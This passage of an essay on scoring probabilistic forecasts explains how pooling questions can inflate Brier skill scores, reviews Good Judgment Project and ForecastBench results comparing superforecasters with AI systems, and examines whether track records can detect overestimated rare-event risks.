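In principle, a user can correct calibration error afterwards without the forecaster's help. Zhu and Ebert, two specialists in checking weather forecasts, point out that poor discrimination can't be corrected this way, because no adjustment of the stated numbers can separate cases that the forecaster did not separate. Ben is therefore far more useful than Anna to someone with plenty of past forecasts to learn from. But the correction requires those past forecasts. We know that Finley's "tornado" meant 28% only because we have the outcomes of 100 such forecasts,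 and using the same 100 to correct and grade him makes his score slightly too good.

The decomposition also shows when a forecaster beats the base rate of her own questions. Her skill score against that base rate is (discrimination − calibration error) / uncertainty, so it is positive only if her discrimination is larger than her calibration error. Merkle and Hartman add that if two people have the same score on the same questions, neither can be better than the other at both discrimination and calibration.

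They also note that when forecasters use many different probabilities, each group contains only a few forecasts, so analysts have to round the forecasts into broader groups first. They add that the estimates of the three parts are biased in small samples.

### How pooling questions can create false skill

Analysts often take a single base rate from a whole set of questions, even if the set mixes common and rare events. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, showed how this can go wrong. They imagined a planet with two islands where nobody can forecast the weather beyond knowing each island's usual range of temperatures. For each island, they simulated 40,000 days of weather and forecasts by drawing both at random from that range, so the forecasts had no connection with the weather on the day. The question each day was whether the temperature would be above zero.

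When the islands had the same climate, the Brier skill score was about zero, as it should be. The score rose steadily as Hamill and Juras made one island warmer and the other colder. The calculation always used a base rate of 50% for both islands. Forecasts were mostly above 50% for the warm island and mostly below it for the cold one, so they appeared skilled although they only reflected each island's climate.

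Pooling questions with different base rates can greatly inflate a skill score. Suppose half the questions in a set have a base rate of 2% and the other half 98%, and Grace forecasts the base rate every time. Her expected Brier score is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 in both halves. The pooled base rate is 50%, which gives a baseline of 0.25, so her skill score is 1 − 0.0196/0.25, or about 92%. Measured against the correct base rate in each half, her skill score is zero, because she knows nothing about any question beyond its base rate.

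In a forecasting tournament, the wording of the questions can have the same effect. "Will the government fall this month?" and "Will the government survive this month?" require the same knowledge, but if the first has a base rate of 2%, the second has a base rate of 98%. If all of Grace's questions were worded the first way, the pooled base rate would be 2% and her skill score would be zero. Rewording half of them the second way would move the pooled base rate to 50% and raise her skill score to 92%. Merkle and Hartman describe a related problem in tournaments whose questions list possible answers. The base rate of "the first answer on the list" has no real meaning across questions about wars, share prices and epidemics, and it changes if someone reorders the lists. They propose averaging the results over the many ways the answers could have been matched up across questions.

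The error also affects real forecasts. Hamill and Juras calculated the "equitable threat score", the modern name for Gilbert's 1884 measure, for 25 winters of rain forecasts for the United States. With the whole country in one table, they got about 0.415. When they divided the country into six classes by how often rain was heavy enough to count, and averaged the results by area, they got about 0.28.

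Their main remedy is to calculate skill separately for groups of questions with similar base rates. For a single figure, they suggest averaging the groups' skill scores. Averaging the groups' Brier scores before calculating skill may not be enough, because the groups with the most uncertain outcomes then dominate the total. Suppose 100 questions have a base rate of 1%, another 100 have a base rate of 50%, and we use the right baseline for each. The baselines, 0.0099 and 0.25, average about 0.13. A forecaster with no skill on the rare events and a skill score of 50% on the common ones gets an overall skill score of 48%. A forecaster who answers all the rare-event questions perfectly but has no skill on the common ones gets only 4%. An overall skill score for a mixed set of questions can therefore be almost useless for judging how well someone forecasts rare events.

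Separating questions into groups also has drawbacks. Each group contains fewer questions, which makes its result less reliable, and someone has to decide which questions belong together. This is fairly easy for rain in Florida and Montana, but much harder for a coup in one country and a default in another.

### Objections to skill scores

The Brier score rewards honesty, but a Brier skill score does not always do so. Jolliffe and Stephenson explain that it depends on where the base rate comes from. If it comes from other data, the baseline is a fixed number and the skill score still rewards honesty. If it comes from the questions being graded, as it often does, the baseline depends on the outcomes, and a forecaster can gain by reporting probabilities that differ from what she believes.

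A set of four questions can show this. Suppose a forecaster knows that the first answer is "yes" and the next two are "no", and believes the fourth has a 50% chance of "yes". If the fourth is "yes", the base rate of the set will be 50% and the baseline 0.25. If it is "no", the base rate will be 25% and the baseline 0.1875. An error of the same size lowers her skill score more in the second case, because her Brier score is divided by a smaller baseline. Her best report is therefore 43%, which gives an expected skill score of 71.4%, compared with 70.8% if she reports the 50% she believes. The advantage disappears as the number of questions grows.

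Taking the base rate from the graded questions is also unfair to her because nobody knew that rate in advance, an objection H. H. Clayton raised in 1889 during the debate over Finley. Murphy notes that using it gives a forecaster no credit for realising that the coming period will differ from the past. If an event used to happen 5% of the time but now happens 1% of the time, always saying 1% scores 0.0099, but that rule uses a rate calculated after the outcomes were known. A person relying on the old rate scores (0.05 − 0.01)² + 0.0099 = 0.0115, which is worse than always saying 0%.

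Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, goes further and argues that it is usually better not to use skill scores at all. One of his reasons is that a skill score of 100% is often unattainable. In Hoessly's simulations with evenly spread chances, perfect forecasters had a Brier score of about 0.167, against 0.25 for the base-rate rule. That gives them a skill score of 33%, which makes it look as if they could have improved a lot, though they could not have improved at all. A fairer scale would end at the best achievable score, but Wheatcroft accepts that nobody can expect to know that score.

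He also shows that the ratio is biased in small samples. In one of his examples, two methods of forecasting a quantity are equally accurate on average, so the skill of one relative to the other should be zero. With ten forecasts each, its expected value is −25%, and with 100 it is still about −2%. The bias arises because the baseline's score depends partly on luck, and dividing by a score that happens to be small has a much bigger effect than dividing by one that happens to be large. (Wheatcroft found a similar bias when he simulated Brier skill scores.) His last objection is that "25% less squared error" means little to anyone and doesn't establish how much more useful the forecasts are.

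Wheatcroft would report the plain difference between the two Brier scores, which has no such bias. This seems right for comparing two forecasters on the same questions. But we still need a baseline to know whether either of them has any skill, and for rare events the differences are so small that they are hard to interpret. At a base rate of 0.1%, only 0.001 separates the base-rate rule from perfect foresight. A forecaster who closed half that gap would improve her score by 0.0005. Most people would dismiss that as a rounding error, but a skill score of 50% shows that her result was remarkable, whether it came from skill or luck. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and the UK Met Office both use skill scores among their headline measures.

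The objections about honesty and bias mostly concern baselines that vary with the outcomes. A baseline fixed in advance from earlier data avoids both problems, but it makes everyone look more skilled in a period that happens to be easy. To catch the pooling error, Hamill and Juras recommend first putting the base-rate forecasts for each group through the same calculation, which takes little effort, and confirming that their skill comes out as zero. Grace's forecasts were base-rate forecasts of this kind, and their skill came out as 92%.

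## How good are superforecasters' scores?

Grace's 92% came entirely from pooling questions with different base rates, so it makes sense to check which questions superforecasters' scores cover, how long before the outcome they made their forecasts, and what a simple rule would have scored. Most published figures come from the Good Judgment Project, which gave superforecasters their name, and from ForecastBench.

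### The Good Judgment Project

The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked professionals for political forecasts up to five years ahead. These experts often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance, according to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015). Later, in 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US agency that funds research for the intelligence services, started a forecasting tournament between five university research groups. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning group, the Good Judgment Project.

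The project recruited volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree and gave them about two hours of tests. The volunteers then made forecasts on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and people could change their forecasts whenever they liked.

After the first year, the project took the five most accurate people from each of its 12 experimental groups and put these 60 "superforecasters" into five teams of 12. It promoted new top performers every year, according to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*. The second-year results are in Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. The next table converts that paper's scores from the 0-to-2 scale to the 0-to-1 scale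 by halving them, and covers questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Group, 2012–13 | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, no training | 0.23 | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Individuals, trained in probability | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Ordinary teams, trained in probability | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives average scores on whole questions for ordinary participants who worked alone and answered more than 30 questions a year. Over the four years, these averages ranged from 0.17 to 0.21 without training and from 0.16 to 0.19 with it (again halved). The best superforecaster of the second year scored 0.07, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Luck probably contributed to that score,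 since it is the best of many.

AI Impacts also reports that even odds on every question that year would have scored 0.265 when halved. This is slightly above 0.25 because some questions had three to five possible answers, and even odds put less probability on the correct answer when there are more answers. If even odds scored about the same on the questions in the table, superforecasters had a skill score of about 53% in the first week and 87% in the last.

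Even odds is a weak baseline, though. Suppose all the questions were yes/no and 20% of the events happened. The base-rate rule, which forecasts 20% every time, would then score 0.16, and superforecasters' first-week skill score would be only 22%. The untrained individuals, at 0.23, would have done much worse than the rule.

The comparison between groups is more reliable because everyone chose from the same list of questions. People could still have improved their scores by choosing easy questions, so Mellers and colleagues also compared each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question. Superforecasters again beat every other group by a wide margin. They were better at both calibration and discrimination, and much of their advantage came from discrimination.

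It is harder to say how much of this was individual talent. The 60 superforecasters had the best first-year records, but they also all worked in teams with other top performers, and teams did better than individuals even among ordinary participants. There was no group of equally good forecasters working alone to compare them with.

### How late updates lower a score

Like GJ Open, the project averaged each person's daily scores, and a forecast stayed in force until the person changed it. This rewards both people who follow the news and people who can predict events far ahead.

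Suppose a question asks whether a minister will resign within 100 days. Helen and Ivan both start at 40%. On day 60 the minister announces that he will leave on day 100. Helen moves to 98% the next day, while Ivan forgets about the question and stays at 40%. Ivan's score is 0.36. Helen scores 0.36 for 60 days and 0.0004 for 40 days, which averages 0.216. Her score is 40% better than Ivan's, although she foresaw no more than he did.

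Updating also helps when nothing happens. The chance of a coup by December, for example, falls as the deadline approaches without one. If there is no coup, a forecaster who starts at 20% and lowers her forecast steadily to zero gets an average Brier score of about 0.013, compared with 0.04 if she stays at 20%.

Superforecasters updated their forecasts more often than other forecasters, making 7.8 per question on average, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams and 1.4 for people working alone.

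Late starters have another advantage. Chang and colleagues explain that the average covers only days on which a person had a forecast, so someone who first answers in the final week avoids the hardest days. But neither effect can explain all of the superforecasters' lead, because their score was already 0.125 in the first week, before most of the useful news had arrived, compared with 0.23 for untrained individuals.

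Sensible updating can also produce a bad score on a single question. In September 2011 the project asked whether government forces would be involved in a fatal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at roughly 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer with a piece of broken glass. Trained teams scored 0.72 on the question, about what a constant forecast of 15% would have scored, and untrained individuals did slightly better at 0.655.

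Superforecasters' scores depend heavily on when they make their forecasts. The same superforecasters scored 0.125 in the first week and 0.035 in the last, and neither number would be a fair standard for someone who never updates a forecast.

### ForecastBench's questions and first results

Forecasters submit one set of forecasts to ForecastBench on a fixed date. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) designed it to test AI systems only on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so that a system cannot have learned the answers in training. Half of the overall score comes from "dataset questions", which a program generates from sources such as stock prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. One such question is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. The other half comes from "market questions", taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

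In July 2024, 39 superforecasters spent nine days on 200 questions. Each had 20 assigned questions and could answer more. About halfway through, they could see each other's forecasts and discuss them. ForecastBench scored the median forecast on each question. On average, about eight superforecasters answered each question, but sometimes only three did. ForecastBench also scored the median forecasts of 500 members of the public, who had an hour each.

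| Initial results | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public's median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Best AI system (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |

These scores are not adjusted for difficulty, but we can compare them directly because all three groups answered the same questions. The superforecasters' lead over each of the other two groups was statistically significant (p < 0.001), though the AI system did better than the superforecasters on 31% of the questions.

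The market scores look better than ordinary Brier scores because many of the questions were still open, and Karger and colleagues scored forecasts on those questions against the latest market price. If the price was 40%, a forecast of 30% scored 0.01. Once the answer was known, the same forecast would score 0.09 if the event didn't happen and 0.49 if it did.

### What the difficulty adjustment does

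The superforecasters' answers all date from 2024, while new AI systems answer new questions, so comparing raw Brier scores would favour whoever had the easier questions. To adjust for this on market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's and adds back the market's average score over the whole pool.

Suppose superforecasters score 0.10 on questions where the price scored 0.12, and an AI system scores 0.09 on other questions where the price scored 0.10. The AI has the better Brier score, but the superforecasters beat the price by 0.02 and the AI beat it by only 0.01. Subtracting these margins from a pool average of 0.08 gives adjusted scores of 0.06 for the superforecasters and 0.07 for the AI, which puts the superforecasters ahead. Dataset questions have no price, so ForecastBench has to estimate their difficulty from how well forecasters did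 on them.

The adjustment assumes that a forecaster's advantage over the market is about the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus found that this is untrue for the average entry, which does better relative to the price when the market is uncertain. But correcting for this changes the superforecasters' advantage over the price only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

In March 2026 the superforecasters' adjusted score was 0.086. The best AI systems, one from the company Cassi AI and one from xAI, had 0.103. It is tempting to put 0.086 into the skill-score formula:

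- Against always saying 50%, skill would be 1 − 0.086/0.25, or about 66%.
- Against a base rate of 10%, skill would be 1 − 0.086/0.09, or about 4%.
- Against a base rate of 9.5%, skill would be zero.

None of these figures is a valid skill score. The formula compares two average squared errors on the same questions, but 0.086 is not an average squared error on any set of questions, because part of it comes from the market's results on questions that the superforecasters never saw. A baseline would need the same adjustment before we could compare it with 0.086. The overall figure also mixes dataset and market questions, whose base rates may differ, so using a single base rate for both could create the kind of false skill that Hamill and Juras described.

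A valid comparison uses unadjusted scores on the same questions. On 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters' unadjusted score was 0.083, and Dominus gives the market price a score of 0.1003. Their skill score relative to the price is therefore 1 − 0.083/0.1003, or about 17%. That is much lower than 66%, but the market is a much harder baseline to beat than a coin toss.

### The claim that AI systems have caught up

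In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters on ForecastBench. Cassi AI's system was the closest. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several models. The institute tested whether each system's overall accuracy differed from the superforecasters':

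| System | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
| xAI, two submissions | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. So the test gives no reason to think they differ, but it doesn't prove they are equally accurate, because a test on a small or noisy sample can miss a real difference.

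The sample is fairly noisy. For market questions, Dominus calculated a 95% interval of 0.0016 to 0.0354 for the superforecasters' advantage over the market price, which is about twice as wide as the 0.017 gap between them and the best AI systems in March. The 57 resolved market questions also count as much in the overall score as 521 resolved dataset forecasts, so each market question has about nine times the weight of a dataset forecast.

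Cassi AI's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first AI system to do so. On dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard. The institute thought the results were more consistent with AI systems matching the superforecasters than beating them, because many of the confidence intervals overlapped substantially.

### Objections to the comparison

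Good Judgment replied a week later in *Not So Fast*, objecting that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts. For comparison, an AI forecast that the blog Astral Codex Ten commissioned in July 2026 took five minutes and cost $8 (*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). Good Judgment therefore has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections still deserve a response.

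The superforecasters' 2024 forecasts can still show how good they are if people forecast about as well now as they did then. But the superforecasters and the AI systems answered different questions, so the comparison depends entirely on the difficulty adjustment. The Forecasting Research Institute agrees that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. Developers have also had two years to study the format of the dataset questions, which were new to the superforecasters.

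Good Judgment also complains that the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update. This is only partly fair, because they had a stage for discussion. However, they had nine days in total and, unlike the Good Judgment Project's teams, could not revise their forecasts over the following months. Good Judgment says that even its most basic commissions usually involve at least 16 superforecasters per question, about twice as many as ForecastBench had. A larger team with more time would probably have scored better.

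Using a median has the opposite effect. It makes the human standard harder to reach, because combining forecasts usually improves the score. If one person says 60%, another says 90% and the event happens, their scores are 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.085. Their average forecast of 75% scores 0.0625. An AI system that matches the superforecasters' median is therefore probably better than a typical superforecaster. However, Cassi AI's system also combines several models, so this is not a comparison between a crowd and a single model.

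More seriously, much of the AI systems' accuracy may come from human traders. ForecastBench gives entrants the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due, and GPT-4.5 submitted exactly that price on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price, and that none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests.

When ForecastBench's own AI models weren't given the market price, their Brier Index on market questions was 51.5%, barely better than always forecasting 50%. With the price, they reached 68.1%, but they would have scored 70.9% by copying it.

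The 442 failures are weak evidence about the best AI systems. Cassi AI's system scored 5.7 points above the score for copying the price, and the superforecasters, who could also see the price, scored 4.7 points above it. Dominus argues that these two can fairly be tested without the correction, because other people had singled them out beforehand. Tested that way, both beat the market (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). The argument is stronger for the superforecasters than for Cassi AI, because the institute singled out Cassi AI's system for coming top of the same leaderboard, so its result may partly reflect the luck that put it there.

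Good Judgment prefers a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The company says the AI system only matched the market and relied heavily on market prices, while superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the cut of September 2025, superforecasters put its probability at 100%, the market's figure was in the low 90s, and the AI's fell below 90% at one point. These forecasts have nearly the same Brier score for that decision. A market forecast of 92% would score 0.0064, and the superforecasters' forecast scores a perfect 0. If the Fed had not cut rates, the superforecasters would have received the worst possible score.

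### AI systems against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus has people and AI systems answer the same new questions, so their scores can be compared without adjusting for difficulty. It pays a group of top forecasters, its "Pros", to compete with the AI systems. Good Judgment cites Metaculus's report that the Pros have won every quarterly contest "by a large margin".

The gap may have narrowed since those contests. Astral Codex Ten estimated that by July 2026 the best AI systems would score about 31 on Metaculus's scale, compared with 36 for the Pros. That estimate was made by extending a trend line and allowing for the extra software that specialist companies build around ordinary AI models, not by testing those systems directly.

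In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, people took the top two places and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. The contest had only about fifty questions, so luck mattered a lot. Partway through the summer contest, Preseen's system had dropped to 40th, and only two of the people in the spring top ten were still in the top ten. Astral Codex Ten concluded that neither the best people nor the best AI systems were clearly better overall, with AI perhaps slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere.

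The Forecasting Research Institute plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. If they and the AI systems answer the same questions, the result will depend much less on the adjustment. Good Judgment would like a contest with continuous updating and questions chosen by people with real decisions to make. It complains that some of ForecastBench's market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, differ little from dataset questions.

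### The questions behind the scores

The evidence suggests that superforecasters are more accurate than other people on fairly short-term questions. In the Good Judgment Project, they were much more accurate than other volunteers on political and economic questions that stayed open for about three months. On ForecastBench, their median forecast was more accurate than the public's, and probably more accurate than the market price too. The best AI systems now seem about as accurate as superforecasters on the same kinds of question.

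A Brier score depends on how hard the questions are, so we can't assume that superforecasters would score 0.086 on other questions. We can also learn very little from that score about long-range forecasts. ForecastBench asks for dataset forecasts at eight horizons, from a week to ten years, but all the superforecasters' dataset forecasts that had come due by August 2026 had horizons of a year or less. Their three-year forecasts come due in July 2027, and their ten-year forecasts in July 2034.

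## Can a track record show who is right about rare events?

Even a good record on short-range questions may be little evidence that a forecaster's 1% forecasts are accurate. If she says 1% when the true chance is 0.01%, the mistake barely worsens her average score. Our ability to detect such errors depends partly on the scoring rule, but mostly on how many questions of this kind she has answered.

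### Is the Brier score too kind to a forecast of 0%?

Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argued that meteorologists should stop using the score because of how it treats very low forecasts. His main example is the one given earlier, in which an event has a true chance of 10% and a constant forecast of 0% gets a better expected score (0.1000) than one of 25% (0.1125). Jewson calls the 0% forecast a disaster because it rules out something that happens one time in ten, while the 25% forecast is only somewhat too high. The same problem occurs with rarer events. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, a forecast of 0% gets a better expected score than a forecast of 1 in 400, though only by about a millionth of a point.

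Jewson would replace the Brier score with the likelihood, the probability that a set of forecasts gave to everything that happened. Its logarithm is the sum of the forecasts' logarithmic scores with the sign reversed, so the likelihood penalizes a mistaken forecast of 0% just as heavily as the logarithmic score does. The difference from the Brier score extends to forecasts above 0%. When the true chance is 10%, any forecast below about 2.3% has a worse expected logarithmic score than a forecast of 25%, but a better expected Brier score.

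But the logarithmic score only helps once the event has happened. Jewson writes that the 25% forecast wins in every sample, which is true only of samples with at least one event. Ten trials contain no event 35% of the time. The likelihood of the 0% forecast is then 1, and that of the 25% forecast is 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.06. For a catastrophe that has never occurred, the logarithmic score has so far favoured whoever said 0%, just as the Brier score has.

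The Brier score's ranking can also be defended by looking at how people use forecasts to decide on precautions. A precaution is worth its cost if the chance of the loss is above some threshold. A farmer who can save a crop by spending 5% of its value should act when the chance of frost is above 5%. If the true chance is 10%, people who rely on a forecast of 0% choose wrongly when their threshold is between 0% and 10%, and people who rely on a forecast of 25% choose wrongly when it is between 10% and 25%. If people's thresholds are evenly spread from 0% to 100%, the average needless loss is half the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance. That is 0.5% of the amount at stake for the 0% forecast and 1.1% for the 25% forecast, so the Brier score ranks them correctly for this group of users.

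The logarithmic score gives the right ranking for a different group, in which about 25 times as many people have thresholds near 1% as near 50%. That seems closer to the case of disasters, where a precaution may cost very little compared with what it protects. Jewson's conclusion is therefore more convincing for disasters than for rain.

### Grading only the disasters

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) showed that the best forecaster can look worse than someone who always predicts disaster if forecasts are judged only on the occasions when a disaster happened. People may judge forecasts this way to give rare events more weight.

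They simulated 10,000 values of a quantity with a predictable part and an unpredictable part, the latter having twice the variance of the former. One forecaster knew the predictable part and forecast it. Another always forecast the long-run average. A third, the "extremist", knew the predictable part but always added 2.5 to it, which is two and a half times the quantity's standard deviation. The table gives their mean squared errors.

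| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the predictable part | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always forecasts the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme outcomes. Proper scoring rules do not prevent this reversal. When Lerch and colleagues had the forecasters state full probability distributions and graded them with the logarithmic score, the extremist again ranked last when scored on all outcomes and first when scored on only the highest 5%.

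Suppose a severe storm has a 10% chance each season, and storms occur in ten of 100 seasons. If we score only those ten seasons, a forecaster who always says 10% gets a Brier score of 0.81, and one who always says 100% gets a perfect 0. Over all 100 seasons, their scores are 0.09 and 0.90, so scoring only the storm seasons favors the worse forecaster. Extinction forecasts have the opposite problem, because people can score them only if extinction doesn't happen.

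Public debate often grades forecasters only on the disasters that happened. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it and seldom asked how many other crises they had predicted. After an earthquake in L'Aquila killed 309 people in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over their failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Allan Murphy, whom Ebert and Milne quote, thought that forecasters generally predict more rare and severe events than occur because people regard a missed disaster as worse than a false alarm. Finley's record fits this, since he forecast a tornado 100 times and only 51 occurred.

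The dilemma is worst when events are hard to predict. When the predictable part was large enough, the forecaster who knew that part beat the extremist even on extreme outcomes. Catastrophes are probably among the events that knowledge helps least to predict.

Lerch and colleagues explain that we can safely select questions by what the forecaster said, but not by what happened. We can take every occasion when she gave a disaster at least a 20% chance, or at most a 1% chance, and see how often it followed. We can also use proper scores that emphasise extremes. One of them averages the Brier scores for questions such as "Will the value exceed this level?" over the dangerous levels only, and includes the days when nothing happened. In the simulation, the extremist again did worst on this score, with 0.575 against 0.018 for the best forecaster. The forecaster who always forecast the average did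 almost as well as the best, with 0.019.

If ordinary scores can't show who is right about rare events, a score that emphasises extremes may not help either, because the emphasis adds no information. In another experiment, Lerch and colleagues tested how often different scores could identify the correct one of two distributions that differed noticeably in their tails. For the far tail, the ordinary logarithmic score did so much more often than scores based only on the tail. The Neyman–Pearson lemma explains why. The most powerful test between two such forecasts compares the likelihoods they gave to all the data, and comparing their logarithmic scores is nearly the same thing.

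### The argument that no record could be long enough

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that forecasters could greatly overestimate rare risks without anyone being able to tell from their records. They imagine one forecaster who gives existential risk from AI a 1% chance and another who gives it one in a million. Even if the first has the better record, they write, she may be slightly better on everyday questions and still overestimate rare events by orders of magnitude.

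Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are evenly spread between 0% and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that he never goes below 1%, so he says 1% when the truth is 0.3% or 0.001%. F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that he would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of beating G on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score. They conclude that overestimation of this kind is "simply empirically undetectable".

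Their derivation, with ε for G's minimum forecast of 1%, goes like this:

1. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which are a fraction ε of the total.
2. On those events, F's expected advantage is roughly ε with the logarithmic score and ε² with the Brier score.
3. Averaged over all events, the advantage is therefore roughly ε² or ε³.
4. A single score has a variance of about 0.1 because of luck, so the average of N scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N).
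5. This must be much smaller than F's advantage, which means that N must be roughly 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. With ε = 0.01, these are 10⁸ and 10¹².

The derivation keeps only the powers of ε, and including the constants makes the numbers even larger. F's advantage is ε²/4 with the logarithmic score and ε³/3 with the Brier score, and the variances are 0.25 and 0.04 respectively. To have a 95% chance of scoring better, F would need about two billion forecasts with the logarithmic score and about two trillion with the Brier score.

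### The same test on shared questions

These enormous numbers depend on F and G forecasting "two different sets of events". Nearly all of the luck in their scores then comes from questions on which they are equally skilled. F may lose because a few more of his 50% events went the wrong way. If both answered the same questions, their forecasts, and therefore their scores, would be identical on 99% of them, and the luck on those questions would cancel exactly.

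The calculation for shared questions starts with an event whose true probability p is below ε. The algebra of honest reporting gives F an expected Brier advantage of (ε − p)². If p is evenly spread between 0 and ε, this averages ε²/3. Only a fraction ε of all questions are of this kind, so the mean advantage over all questions is:

mean difference = ε × ε²/3 = ε³/3

This is the same small advantage as before, but there is now much less luck to hide it. The difference between the two scores changes by 2(ε − p) depending on whether the event happens, so its variance on one such question is 4(ε − p)² × p(1 − p). Averaging over p and multiplying by ε gives:

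variance of the difference ≈ ε⁴/3

For F to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead, the mean must be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, which requires:

N = 1.645² × (ε⁴/3) / (ε³/3)² ≈ 8.1/ε²

With ε = 1%, that is about 81,000 questions. For the logarithmic score, the mean and the variance of the difference are both about ε²/4, which gives N ≈ 10.8/ε², or about 108,000 questions.

| Score | Different questions, original estimate | Different questions, with constants | Same questions |
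|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 100 million | 2 billion | 108,000 |
| Brier | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 81,000 |

The figures for shared questions are rough because they assume that the total difference follows a bell curve. Only about 810 of the 81,000 questions have a true probability below 1%, and those probabilities average 0.5%, so only about four of those events should happen. With so few events, the distribution of the total difference is lopsided. A calculation that treats the number of events as random gives F a 93% chance of beating G instead of 95%. The difference between 81,000 and 108,000 is also too small to mean much.

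The other 80,000 or so questions add nothing to the comparison. They are included only because Narayanan and Kapoor spread the true probabilities evenly, which makes questions below 1% rare. A real question set could have far more of these low-probability questions, as ForecastBench's many nearly settled market questions suggest. If F and G answered only questions whose true probability was below 1%, about 810 would be enough.

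### Counting what happened after each 1% forecast

In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so we can't use them to pick out those 810 questions in advance. But we can use G's forecasts, because he says 1% each time. We can collect all his 1% forecasts and count how many of the events happened, without needing F.

If 1% is right and the questions are independent, the chance that none of n events happens is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299. So if G has said 1% about 300 times and nothing has happened, we can reject his 1% at the usual 5% level of significance. The general rule is about 3 divided by the stated probability:

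| Stated probability | Questions without a single event needed to reject it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.38% | 787 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

Whether this exposes an overestimate depends on how large the overestimate is. If the true chances are one in a million, 299 questions will almost certainly pass without an event, and G's error will be clear. If they are 0.1%, the chance of seeing no events is about 74%. If they are 0.5%, that chance falls to 22%, and we would need about 2,000 questions to have a roughly 80% chance of telling 0.5% from 1%.

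The largest overestimates are therefore the easiest to find. Narayanan and Kapoor were worried about people who say 1% when the true probability is one in a million. A few hundred suitable questions would show whether someone habitually does that.

The opposite mistake, giving too low a probability, can show up sooner. If someone gives each of 50 events a 0.1% chance and at least one happens, that is already surprising, because the chance of it would be less than 5% if 0.1% were right. If the true chance of each event is 1%, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the 50 will happen and count against the forecasts.

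Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the overall score hides these errors. G's habit worsens his Brier score by an average of 0.00000033. An error of 0.06 percentage points on every question would have the same effect, and no human forecaster is that accurate. A person who is slightly better than her rivals on elections and slightly worse on disasters will therefore have the better overall score. We can see the error only when we separate the low forecasts from the rest.

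### Two forecasts of one event

The outcome of a single question can also be evidence, though the two possible outcomes are not equally strong evidence. The median forecast for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Suppose for now that these forecasts were about an ordinary event whose outcome everyone will see.

- If the event doesn't happen, the lower forecast gave that outcome a probability of 99.62% and the higher one 97%. The evidence favours the lower forecast by a factor of 99.62/97 = 1.03.
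- If the event happens, the evidence favours the higher forecast by a factor of 3/0.38 = 7.9.

Someone who initially thought both forecasters equally likely to be right would give the lower one a 50.7% chance of being right if the event did not occur, and the higher one an 89% chance if it did. The event not occurring is the likelier result, but it is almost uninformative. On many independent questions with the same two forecasts, it would take about 113 without an event to favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1. A single event would cancel the evidence from about 78 questions without one.

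After extinction, nobody would be left to apply the factor of 7.9. People could only ever collect the factor of 1.03 as evidence from the outcome itself, and they would have to wait until 2100.

### What remains of the argument

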